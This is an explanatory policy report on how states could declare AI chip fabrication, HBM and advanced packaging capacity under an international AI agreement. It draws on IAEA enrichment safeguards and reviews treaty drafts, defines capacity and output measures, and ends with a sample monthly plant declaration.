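# Declaring semiconductor fabrication and advanced packaging capacity under an AI agreement

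## How AI chips are made and who makes them

A production declaration is a state's formal report of the plants that make AI chips or their main parts, with their capacity and output. The term comes from arms control, where a party declares what it holds or makes. Other parties, or an international body acting for them, then check whether the declaration is true, which is called verification. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and the plants that handle it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the figures. The Chemical Weapons Convention works in much the same way for certain chemical plants. No agreement in force requires a state to declare its production of AI chips, though several proposed treaties would.

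AI chips, or accelerators, are processors that do the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Prominent families include Nvidia's Blackwell, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Declaring this production, or checking a declaration, requires knowing which manufacturing steps happen in which building.

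### From design file to server

Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip with a large memory, is a convenient example of how AI chips are made. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and produces a set of files that describe the chip's physical layout. Nvidia owns no fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers, so it sends those files to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

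The wafer arrives at TSMC's fab as a thin disc of very pure silicon, 300 mm across. Over roughly three months, the fab builds circuits on it layer by layer. For each layer, it lays down a film, coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, prints a pattern with light using a lithography machine called a scanner, and etches away the unwanted material. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nm light and need only one pass to print fine patterns that take a DUV scanner several.

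Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing process a node and name it 7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm and so on. The number is a label and no longer the length of anything on the chip. TSMC markets the B300's process as 4 nm, while Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the notes to a dataset on chip components, places it in the company's 5 nm family. Unless the agreement defined the nodes, a state declaring its output by node name could leave its 4 nm wafers out of its 5 nm total without making a clearly false declaration.

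The finished wafer carries a grid of identical dies, each of them a piece of patterned silicon that will become one processor or part of one. A scanner can print an area of at most 26 by 33 mm in one exposure, which caps the size of a die at 858 mm². Nvidia works close to that limit and puts two large dies in each B300. A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies of area $S$ that fit on a wafer of diameter $d$:

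$$N \approx \frac{\pi d^2}{4S} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2S}}$$

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the partial dies at the round edge. For a 300 mm wafer and an 800 mm² die, the result is about 65. Some of those dies will be defective, and chipmakers closely guard the yield, which is the share that works. At an illustrative yield of 70%, the wafer would give about 45 good dies, enough for 22 B300s. At 50% it would give enough for 16, so two people could honestly estimate quite different numbers of chips from the same number of wafers.

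Memory comes from another company, usually in another country. A processor can do arithmetic only as fast as memory can supply it with numbers, so most AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor. To make it, a memory company takes dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, grinds them thin, stacks them, and wires them together through holes in the silicon. A base die at the bottom passes data between the stack and the processor. The B300 carries 288 GB of HBM3E memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), more than double the 141 GB of the earlier H200. That takes eight stacks of twelve memory dies each, so a B300 contains 96 memory dies and only two processor dies. Memory grew from about half of the component cost of leading AI chips at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025.

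Advanced packaging joins processor dies and HBM stacks closely enough for them to work as one chip. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. After the fab has tested the logic wafer and sawn it into dies, the packaging plant sets the good dies and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring with room for far more connections than an ordinary package has. It then mounts the interposer on a substrate, the small board that links the chip to the outside world. The industry also counts CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, but these wafers carry interposers, so they can't meaningfully be added to a count of logic wafers. A failure at this stage is expensive because the good dies and memory already in the package may have to be scrapped.

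After a final test, other companies mount the packages on boards and build them into servers, many of which hold eight packages. The chips then belong in the agreement's register of finished AI chips and their owners and locations, which it might call a chip inventory.

Epoch AI assumes that a chip is sold about ten weeks after its logic wafer is finished, with a range of eight to fourteen weeks, and about eight weeks after packaging starts. Nvidia's balance sheet for January 2026 showed $8.8 billion of unfinished products and another $8.8 billion of finished but unsold products. Epoch AI estimates that about 70% of the unfinished stock had already used memory and packaging capacity. A chip that leaves the fab in one quarter may reach a customer in the next, or several quarters later if an export licence is delayed. An agreement that counts "production" therefore has to specify the stage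 at which a chip counts as produced.

It also needs a unit, since AI chips differ widely in power. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, a batch of $n$ chips has a capacity of

$$n \times \frac{r_{\text{chip}}}{r_{\text{H100}}}$$

AI chips can be counted in H100-equivalents by comparing the peak number of 8-bit arithmetic operations each chip can perform per second with that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

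Chip counts alone can miss much of the growth in computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of short findings, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the quarter before. The computing power in those shipments doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the mix had shifted to stronger models. H100-equivalents are also an incomplete measure, because they are based on peak specifications and leave out memory and the links between chips. Over one recent year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold by Epoch AI's measure, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

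### How few firms hold each step

TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has around 90% of world capacity at 5 nm and below, with a range of 85% to 95% because the widely cited 90% figure may also include 7 nm. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of revenue in the foundry market, the business of making chips to other companies' designs, in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. These revenue shares are firmer than the capacity estimate, but they cover every kind of chip, down to simple power controllers, so they understate TSMC's share at the nodes used for leading AI chips. TSMC is moving toward those nodes, and 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, reported third-quarter revenue of $46.72 billion,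 with 69% of wafer revenue coming from 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm.

TSMC is no longer the only company at the leading edge of chipmaking. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). These were processors for personal computers and phones, but a fab that can make them well has most of what it needs to make the logic die of an AI accelerator. A list that included only TSMC's plants would therefore soon be out of date.

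Packaging is about as concentrated. TSMC controls essentially all CoWoS capacity, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components. Analysts put that capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026, roughly a sevenfold rise. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so a declaration would supply a number that nobody outside the company now has.

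This part of the list could grow to include companies that package and test chips for others, known as OSATs. They mostly do simpler work, but the largest, ASE of Taiwan, is moving into advanced packaging, including for AI processors, as Zeng (2026) describes in *Foundry 2.0*. Taiwanese and Chinese firms hold over 70% of the OSAT market.

Three companies make nearly all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026); the shares add up to 101% because of rounding. A year earlier, SK hynix had 64% and Samsung only 15%. Samsung may since have taken the lead. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein of third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Bernstein based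 the estimate on South Korean export statistics for each region, without any figures from the two companies. The ranking matters little for a declaration as long as the same three companies are covered, but one year's market shares would be a poor guide to how much each plant should report the next year. Logic fabs are also involved in making HBM, since Samsung's foundry business now takes orders for the base dies of HBM stacks.

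ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes EUV scanners, and TSMC and the memory makers all buy from it.

China has a separate supply chain, which Huawei turned to after US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. SMIC makes the logic dies for Huawei's Ascend chips, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The leading Chinese candidate to supply the HBM is the memory company CXMT, which had 10% of the world DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research.

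### Why an agreement might start at the factory

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months, compared with about sixfold growth in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had only just begun to ship.

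Growth at this pace makes the factory a better place to start counting chips than it would be in a mature industry. If sales grow steadily by a factor $g$ each year, the total ever sold grows by the same factor, and chips from the latest year make up a share $1 - 1/g$ of it. At $g = 2.5$ that is 60%, and the latest two years make up 84%. If an agreement began counting chips at the factory gate tomorrow and growth continued at this pace, within a year the count would cover more than half of all the AI computing power ever sold, even if inspectors never found any older chips.

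Older chips are much harder to find because they scatter once they leave the plant. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Nearly all of these chips had passed through one company's plants, where somebody could have counted them. A count would have shown how many chips existed and, with shipping records, where each was meant to go, but not where they went afterwards.

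The United States has received 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI. But most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, which few governments recognise as a state and which is outside most treaties. The IAEA has inspected nuclear plants there for decades under a special arrangement that involves the United States. An AI agreement would need a similar arrangement for the most important plants on its list.

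If the agreement froze sales at their rate on the day it took effect, chips counted at the factory would make up about 48% of the total after one year and 65% after two, compared with 60% and 84% if sales kept growing. Older chips also stay useful for a long time. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, and chips go on running smaller models well after that. A state with a large stock from before the agreement could keep using it for years without any of it appearing in a production declaration.

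## What enrichment plants declare, and how far the comparison holds

The closest working model for declaring chip factories is how states declare uranium enrichment plants. Natural uranium contains only 0.71% uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that fuels reactors and bombs, and nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of U-235 to between 2% and 5% for most power reactors and to around 90% for weapons. The plant feeds uranium hexafluoride gas into centrifuges that spin so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. One centrifuge separates the isotopes only slightly, so operators link many into a cascade, which produces an enriched stream (the product) and a depleted stream (the tails). The industry measures a plant's capacity in separative work units (SWU) a year.

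A cascade that makes reactor fuel can also make weapons material if the operator reconnects it or feeds the product back through. Inspectors therefore have to check both how much uranium a plant handles and what the plant does with it.

### What a state reports

Under a 1992 decision by the IAEA's board, a state must send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build an enrichment plant, according to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009). The operator fills in a questionnaire on the plant's location, purpose, nominal capacity and equipment layout, the route uranium takes through the plant, and how staff will measure it. Inspectors may then visit every month during construction to check that the building matches the drawings.

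Once the plant is running, the operator records every cylinder of uranium that enters or leaves, and the state uses these records to report regularly to the IAEA. According to Whitaker's training manual for IAEA inspectors, *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (2019), a plant with a capacity of 1 million SWU a year uses about 200 large cylinders of feed annually and fills about 190 smaller cylinders with product and 170 large ones with tails. That is only about eleven full cylinders a week. Inspectors come monthly, or three to six times a year at short notice, and weigh and test a random selection large enough to give a 50% chance of detecting a problem. Once a year the operator takes stock of everything in the plant, and at a large plant ten inspectors may spend five working days checking the result.

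Stocktaking yields a figure called material unaccounted for (MUF), the gap between what the books show and what the operator finds:

$$\text{MUF} = (P_B + X - Y) - P_E$$

Here $P_B$ is the opening stock, $X$ the receipts, $Y$ the shipments and $P_E$ the closing stock. Suppose a plant opens the year with 100 kg of U-235, receives 1,000 kg and ships 980 kg. The books show 120 kg. If the operator measures 118 kg, the MUF is 2 kg.

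Nobody can weigh and sample uranium perfectly, so a small gap may be only measurement error. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary gives the expected uncertainty in closing the balance at an enrichment plant as a relative standard deviation of 0.002, or 0.2%. For the 1,000 kg that passed through the example plant, that is 2 kg, so the missing 2 kg is unremarkable. A gap of 10 kg would be five standard deviations, far too large to attribute to measurement error.

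The same 0.2% standard deviation makes losses harder to detect at larger plants. The 200 feed cylinders of Whitaker's plant would hold about 12 tonnes of U-235, and 0.2% of that is 24 kg. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of 75 kg of U-235 in low-enriched form within a year, about three times as much. The plant at Eunice in the United States is far larger, with a capacity of about 4.8 million SWU a year, as estimated by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. At that size the standard deviation would be around 115 kg, and a loss of 75 kg would be hard to distinguish from measurement error. The 0.2% figure dates from the 1970s, and a well-run plant should now do better. The errors Whitaker lists for weighing, sampling and analysing a cylinder combine to about 0.13% at 95% confidence, or a standard deviation of roughly 0.07%.

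However accurate the scales, material accounting also can't catch an operator who brings in undeclared uranium, enriches it and takes it away, because the declared material still balances. Inspectors have to see the cascades to catch this.

### Getting inspectors into the centrifuge hall

Governments and inspectorates argued over access to the centrifuge halls for more than a decade. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had a joint enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, where the operators refused to let inspectors into the hall, a former IAEA official recalls in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews by the American national laboratory PNNL. From outside, inspectors could not rule out that uranium was being diverted or enriched beyond the declared level. The operators had reason to worry about their secrets, because in the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan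 had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which later passed them to Iran and others through Khan's network.

Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, in November 1980. The negotiations took two and a half years, according to Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*. Even these allies struggled to agree. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker 2017) uses released government documents to show that by late 1981 the British and West German governments feared the Dutch would make their own arrangement for Almelo. West Germany and Japan also disagreed with the United States about whether safeguards should look for undeclared activity at all. The negotiators never settled that question, but they agreed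 on what inspectors would do.

Their solution was limited-frequency unannounced access. At plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less, inspectors may ask to enter the cascade hall at times the operator can't predict. Durst and colleagues put the usual frequency at four to fourteen visits a year, with entry within two hours of the request. Inspectors walk the hall and compare it with reference photographs, looking for unreported points for adding or removing uranium and for cascades reconnected in series. They also measure the enrichment of the uranium in the pipes from outside and wipe surfaces to collect particles.

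Inspectors can tell what a cascade is doing from its pipework, so they do not need to open the centrifuge casings, which hide the secret rotors, bearings and other internal parts. Operators generally refuse video cameras in the hall, and photographs stay at the plant in a cabinet sealed jointly by the IAEA and the national authority. An operator who wanted to hide illicit piping would have two hours to remove it and clean away the particles before inspectors entered.

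Such methods need a place to be developed and tested. Urenco (2024), the company that runs the three-nation project's plants, announced a centre at its Capenhurst site in England for testing verification technology and training inspectors. A chipmaker could offer an old production line for the same purpose, which would let governments find out what inspectors learn from a fab before they enter a working plant.

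### Watching the factories that make centrifuges

A state could also build centrifuges in secret and install them at a site inspectors have never visited. The Additional Protocol, which many states have signed to give the IAEA wider powers, addresses part of this problem. It requires states to declare where they assemble centrifuges or make rotor tubes, the cylinders that spin inside them. Britain's version, published by the IAEA, requires a description of the "scale of operations" at listed sites linked to nuclear work in states without nuclear weapons. This is a much looser requirement than a monthly count.

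Under the 2015 nuclear deal with six major powers, Iran accepted 20 years of containment and surveillance (seals, cameras and similar measures) for its centrifuge rotors and bellows, the flexible joints between rotor tubes, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The IAEA described continuous surveillance of the places where Iran made and stored centrifuges, a measure beyond the Additional Protocol. The monitoring also covered important machine tools, such as those that shape metal rotors.

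The deal rewarded Iran with extensive sanctions relief. Its text, in the UN Security Council's *UNSC Res 2231*, commits the European Union to end nuclear-related sanctions on banking, oil, shipping and much else, and the United States to lift many of its own. A state not under sanctions would have less reason to accept cameras in its workshops.

The surveillance also didn't last. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran stopped implementing the deal's transparency measures in 2021 and removed IAEA cameras in 2022, and the agency could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had. Inspectors who return after such a gap can count the machines they see, but they can't easily show that there are no others. A similar gap in monitoring chip production would also be serious, because at recent growth rates a single missed year would cover more than half of the computing power ever sold.

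Iran also shows that a declaration is of little use without inspections or design information. It declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but had still not let the IAEA inspect it by November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). CNA's edition of the same story (2026) reported that inspectors had not seen the design plans either. The IAEA therefore knew that the plant existed but had almost no information for checking its purpose.

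Centrifuge workshops may be a better comparison for chip fabs than enrichment plants are. An AI chip, like a centrifuge, is a machine that works for years, and the data centre that houses it corresponds to the enrichment plant. On this view, a production declaration extends the rotor declarations of the Additional Protocol, and the surveillance in Iran is its most demanding precedent. This record is shorter and less successful than the half-century of accounting for uranium.

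### What carries over

Both industries have few plants and are hard to enter. Six states held the centrifuge technology that mattered to the Hexapartite talks, and three companies make nearly all the world's HBM. A verification body could know every important declared site and design an arrangement for each, as the IAEA does in documents called facility attachments. But centrifuges have proved easier to copy than leading chip tools. Pakistan and Iran built enrichment programmes under export controls, while ASML remains the only maker of EUV scanners.

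Both industries also rely on machines that inspectors can count. Iran was running about 6,000 of its basic IR-1 centrifuges in August 2021, each with an estimated capacity of 0.8 SWU a year, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. Together they could provide about 4,800 SWU a year, close to the roughly 5,000 needed to turn natural uranium into enough material for one bomb. Inspectors could make a similar estimate for a fab by counting its lithography scanners, but they would need more assumptions because a wafer also passes through hundreds of other tools.

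The nuclear precedent is most useful on secrecy, which matters in both enrichment plants and fabs. The Hexapartite negotiators gave inspectors access to features that revealed misuse without revealing the design. In a fab, the equivalent might be to show inspectors the wafers that enter and leave, but not the process recipes. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues more broadly that good preparation would reduce the secrecy problem to a level that states have managed before. Nearly all states have disclosed the sites of their nuclear energy plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed nuclear weapon bases to each other.

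Baker's argument concerns checks on the chips in data centres, so it applies only partly to fabs. A data centre's owner fears theft of data and software, whereas a chipmaker fears that rivals will learn its yields and recipes, and some of those rivals belong to governments that would sit on the verification body. Baker also concedes that states currently give AI security too low a priority to accept verification as costly as nuclear verification, although this could change.

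The nuclear record gives some grounds for confidence. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of the IAEA's system, which combines full safeguards with the Additional Protocol. But only a few attempts to cheat under it are known, so it has not been severely tested. The earlier system concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a bomb while under inspection. A system based only on production declarations would have the same weakness.

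### Where the comparison fails

The rules have always been lighter for the United States and China, the states that matter most here. They are among the five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, which don't have to place all their enrichment plants under safeguards. China does not publish its enrichment capacity, so outsiders have to estimate it plant by plant, as *China's Uranium Enrichment* (Zhang, 2025) does. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China would have to be more open about chip plants than they have had to be about uranium enrichment. The other main chipmaking places, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, are used to IAEA inspectors.

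Uranium is also easier than chips to classify by use. Most enriched uranium and most chips are for civilian use, but an inspector can tell from the percentage of U-235 whether a cylinder holds reactor fuel or something close to weapons material. An enrichment plant handles essentially one substance at a few concentrations, whereas a 5 nm fab may make phone processors and AI accelerators on the same equipment. The same accelerator can train a model that an agreement permits or one that it bans, so counting chips can show how much computing power a state has but not what the state does with it.

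Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because they are discrete. The IAEA treats a store of sealed, numbered items differently from a plant that processes loose material. In the store, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any gap calls for an explanation. Finished AI chips with serial numbers would fall in the same category as the stored items.

Material accounting is harder to apply earlier in chip production, at the fab and the packaging plant. Apart from small residues, the uranium that enters a cascade leaves it as product or tails, so the weights in and out must agree. The number of working chips a wafer yields varies, and an estimate of B300 output from the wafer count alone could be wrong by more than a quarter, over a hundred times the IAEA's 0.2% figure for enrichment plants. A chip material balance would also need counts of good dies and packages, which only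 the manufacturer has.

An AI agreement, however, could tolerate much larger errors. A bomb needs a fixed amount of material, for which the IAEA uses a figure of 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium, so a tiny share of a large plant's throughput can be enough. There is no equivalent fixed amount for computing power. If inspectors had missed 0.2% of the 20 million AI chips that the largest designers shipped by the end of 2025, 40,000 chips would have gone uncounted. That is enough for a substantial data centre, but it would not have changed the balance between major powers. An error of 20% could well have done so. Where an agreement should draw the line between the two depends on how much computing power its parties consider dangerous.

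Chip inspectors also have the advantage that chips become obsolete much faster than uranium decays. U-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a kilogram hidden in 1990 is as useful today as it was then, and an error in a state's first declaration remains a problem indefinitely. Leading chips typically drop out of frontier training after about four years, so a hidden stock of them probably loses much of its importance within a decade.

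Finished wafers are easier to hide than cylinders of uranium, however. A full feed cylinder needs a crane, while a box of 25 finished wafers weighs a few kilograms and could hold the processor dies for about 550 B300s. Uranium emits gamma rays, so inspectors can measure enrichment through the steel wall of a cylinder, and particles collected on a cloth can reveal what a plant did in the past. A fab has no comparable trace to show that it made accelerators last year and not phone chips. The best physical evidence is in the chips. A laboratory that opens one can often tell which company's process made it, but inspectors first have to obtain the chip.

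## Deciding what a production declaration must report

An agreement could use production declarations to track every new chip, to limit how fast a party could build up computing power after leaving, or to cap production. Each purpose needs different figures.

To track chips, a verification body needs a count of the finished chips leaving each plant and a serial number for each one, so that it can find the same chips later in the chip inventory. To limit breakout, meaning a build-up after a party withdraws, it needs to know capacity. A party that has left can run its factories at full speed and finish the wafers already inside them, so its past output is a poor guide to what it could make next year. To enforce a cap, the body needs annual output in a unit that weights chips by performance, such as the H100-equivalent, but not serial numbers.

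### What the treaty proposals ask for

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most complete treaty text on chip production. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The draft would ban the largest AI training runs and require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions.

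Under Article VI of the draft, monitoring of chip production runs from fabrication through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and installation, and covers HBM as well as logic chips. If the technical body can't track what a plant makes, or hasn't yet set up the means to do so, the plant must stop making AI chips until the body declares the tracking acceptable. An operator that wants to keep producing therefore has a strong reason to hand over its figures.

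Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, also treat a halt as the fallback if tracking fails, and consider it feasible because so few plants would have to stop. They assess only technical feasibility, not the commercial cost of idle fabs. A halt would still require declarations. Scher and colleagues note that even under a ban on all new AI chips, someone would have to check that plants were making only other kinds of chip.

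The draft is stricter about equipment than about chips. Parties may normally sell AI chips to one another as long as the technical body tracks the sale, but a sale of chipmaking equipment needs the consensus of the Executive Council, which must consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Sales of either to non-parties face a presumption of denial. Equipment is treated more strictly because a chip stays useful for a few years, while a factory can make chips for many, and a state could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. *The Closing Window* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the period before any agreement, and urges governments to let equipment go only to places likely to accept verification later.

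This rule would shift power between the two leading members, from the United States toward China. The United States already restricts China's access to chipmaking tools, so a veto would give it little new power. China, however, would be able to block transfers such as a Dutch scanner bound for a South Korean memory plant. The United States might well refuse such a rule. A weaker rule that only required parties to declare each transfer would still give the verification body a list of tools.

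The draft also lets the Executive Council limit annual production, with room to replace old chips and expand modestly. The limit is meant to prevent "excess chip production capacity", but it can't do that alone, because a half-idle plant can stay under the cap while keeping all its tools. Under the withdrawal clause, a departing party must give 12 months' notice and, within that period, remove or disable its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other parties could judge whether it had done so fully only if they already had a list of those clusters and equipment.

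Article VI does not require a production report. It leaves the monitoring methods and the definitions of AI chips, production facilities and relevant hardware to annexes that negotiators would have to write. The nearest model is Article V, on data centres. Within 120 days, each party submits a register of its larger chip clusters with the location, type, quantity and available serial numbers of the chips. It updates the register at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving chips.

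Other proposals have similar gaps. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include production tracking, three include fab inspections and only two include production caps. Caps may also take longer to set up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates fab monitoring as deployable now and full production controls as a near-term prospect.

In an earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose tracking production with a registry of plants, custody records for components that move between firms, and inspections to check that a fab has the capacity its owner claims. They think such inspections could begin within a year, given strong political will. But they don't define capacity, and they leave many details of production tracking to future work. They also warn that basic serial numbers wouldn't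 withstand a determined adversary. A more secure identity for each chip might take one to three years to develop.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, suggests that inspectors could estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. Floor area limits what the plant could make if its owner filled it with tools, while the machine count limits what it can make now. Inspectors would still need a declared figure to compare with these limits, and the survey doesn't specify one.

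The compute registry proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a production declaration. Chipmakers would report production volumes, technical specifications, sales records and destinations. Auditors would check these entries against fab logs, customs papers and buyers' records, sometimes without warning. Under a separate scheme, countries or blocs would allocate production quotas to their own chipmakers, and the chipmakers would log every wafer batch in a tamper-proof ledger.

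The proposal doesn't define "volume" or set a reporting interval. Its ledger records wafers, so checking them against its chip quotas requires knowing the yield. Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest using performance benchmarks to decide which chips count. Nobody can run a benchmark on an unfinished wafer, so the operator would have to state in advance which product each batch will become.

### Defining capacity and output

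Design capacity is the number of wafers a month that a plant could start if it had every tool in its plans. Installed capacity is the number it could start with the tools now in place and working. A wafer passes through many groups of tools, and the slowest group sets the limit:

$$C = \min_i \frac{n_i \, r_i \, a_i \, H}{p_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tools in group $i$, $r_i$ the wafers each can process in an hour, $a_i$ the share of time they are available, $H$ the hours in the month and $p_i$ the number of times each wafer passes through the group. Capacity depends on the product because $p_i$ does. If a new chip needs 20% more passes through the slowest group, a plant with a capacity of 20,000 wafers drops to about 16,700 with the same tools. A declaration therefore has to name a reference product, or an operator could lower its declared capacity by choosing a complicated one.

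Wafer starts are the wafers that enter the first processing step during the month, and wafer completions are those that leave the last one. Fabs also run test wafers to check their tools, and the rules should exclude these from both counts but require the operator to list them separately. Otherwise an operator could pass off production wafers as tests.

A good die is one that passes its electrical test well enough to go into at least one product. Chip designers often switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell it in a weaker model, so under a narrower definition a plant could write off usable dies as defective. A finished package is one that has passed its final test, which is a sensible point to count a chip as produced and record its serial number.

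Scrap is whatever the plant rejects during production. The MIRI draft treats a broken AI chip as working until the technical body certifies its destruction, and the same rule could apply to rejected dies and wafers. Work in progress is everything the plant has started but neither finished nor scrapped by the date of the count, including good dies in storage.

For wafers in the fab, these quantities must satisfy

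$$W_{\text{end}} = W_{\text{start}} + S - F - R$$

where $W$ is the number of wafers in progress at the start or end of the month, $S$ is starts, $F$ is completions and $R$ is scrapped wafers.

The measures can differ widely, as a hypothetical plant shows. It makes one accelerator model, which has two processor dies, and packages it on the same site. The plant started 10,000 wafers in January, 12,000 in February, 14,000 in March and 16,000 in April. Wafers take three months to process, so those completed in April were started in January. About 4% of wafers fail during processing, each completed wafer has 65 dies of which 70% work, and 95% of packages pass their final test. In April the packaging line is still using dies made in earlier months, when output was lower.

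| Measure | April figure | Finished chips this would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Design capacity | 30,000 wafer starts a month | 622,000 |
| Installed capacity | 20,000 wafer starts a month | 415,000 |
| Wafer starts | 16,000 wafers | 332,000 |
| Wafer completions | 9,600 wafers | 207,000 |
| Good dies | 436,800 dies | 207,000 |
| Finished packages | 142,500 packages | 142,500 |
| Scrap | 400 wafers, 187,200 dies, 7,500 packages | None |
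| Wafers in progress on 30 April | 41,400 wafers | 871,000 |

A state could truthfully report this plant's monthly production as 142,500 chips or its monthly capacity as 622,000. Under a cap of 150,000 chips a month, the plant would comply if the agreement counted finished packages but would be at more than twice the cap if it counted wafer starts. A cap on packages alone would also let the plant stockpile good dies to package later. In April its stockpile grew by 136,800 dies, enough for about 65,000 chips.

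Installed capacity and work in progress are the important figures for breakout. If the plant's owner left the agreement on 30 April, the wafers already in the fab would yield about six times as many chips as the plant finished in April. Running at full installed capacity would then produce nearly three times April's output each month, with no new tools.

### A sample declaration

A declaration for one plant could fit on a page. Filled in for the invented plant, it might look like this:

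| Field | Entry for April | When due |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plant | Registration number, operator, address, buildings; logic fabrication, packaging and final test on site | Once, with changes within 30 days |
| 2. Design capacity | 30,000 wafer starts a month; dates of planned expansions | Yearly, and 180 days before an expansion |
| 3. Installed capacity | 20,000 wafer starts a month for the reference product; list of main tools with serial numbers | Every 90 days |
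| 4. Wafers | In progress on 1 April: 35,400; started: 16,000; completed: 9,600; scrapped: 400; in progress on 30 April: 41,400 | Monthly |
| 5. Products | Share of wafer starts by product: accelerator A, 100%; test wafers listed separately | Monthly |
| 6. Good dies | In store on 1 April: 90,000; made: 436,800; used: 300,000; in store on 30 April: 226,800 | Monthly |
| 7. HBM stacks | In store on 1 April: 300,000; received: 1,250,000; used: 1,200,000; in store on 30 April: 350,000 | Monthly |
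| 8. Packages | Assembled: 150,000; passed: 142,500; failed and awaiting destruction: 7,500 | Monthly |
| 9. Computing power | 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip; 356,250 in total | Monthly |
| 10. Shipments | Model, quantity, buyer and destination; serial number of each chip | Quantity 14 days ahead; serial numbers on dispatch |
| 11. Corrections | Month, field, old figure, new figure, reason | With each monthly report |
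| 12. Signature | Plant manager and responsible government official | With every report |

Monthly reports would be due 30 days after the month ends. A separate memory plant would report its DRAM wafers, memory dies and finished stacks instead of fields 4 to 6. A packaging plant without a fab would record the dies it receives.

The first report needs special care because it sets the opening balance. If the agreement took effect on 1 April, the 35,400 wafers already in progress could become about 750,000 chips. An operator that left them out could finish those chips over the next three months without ever declaring the wafers.

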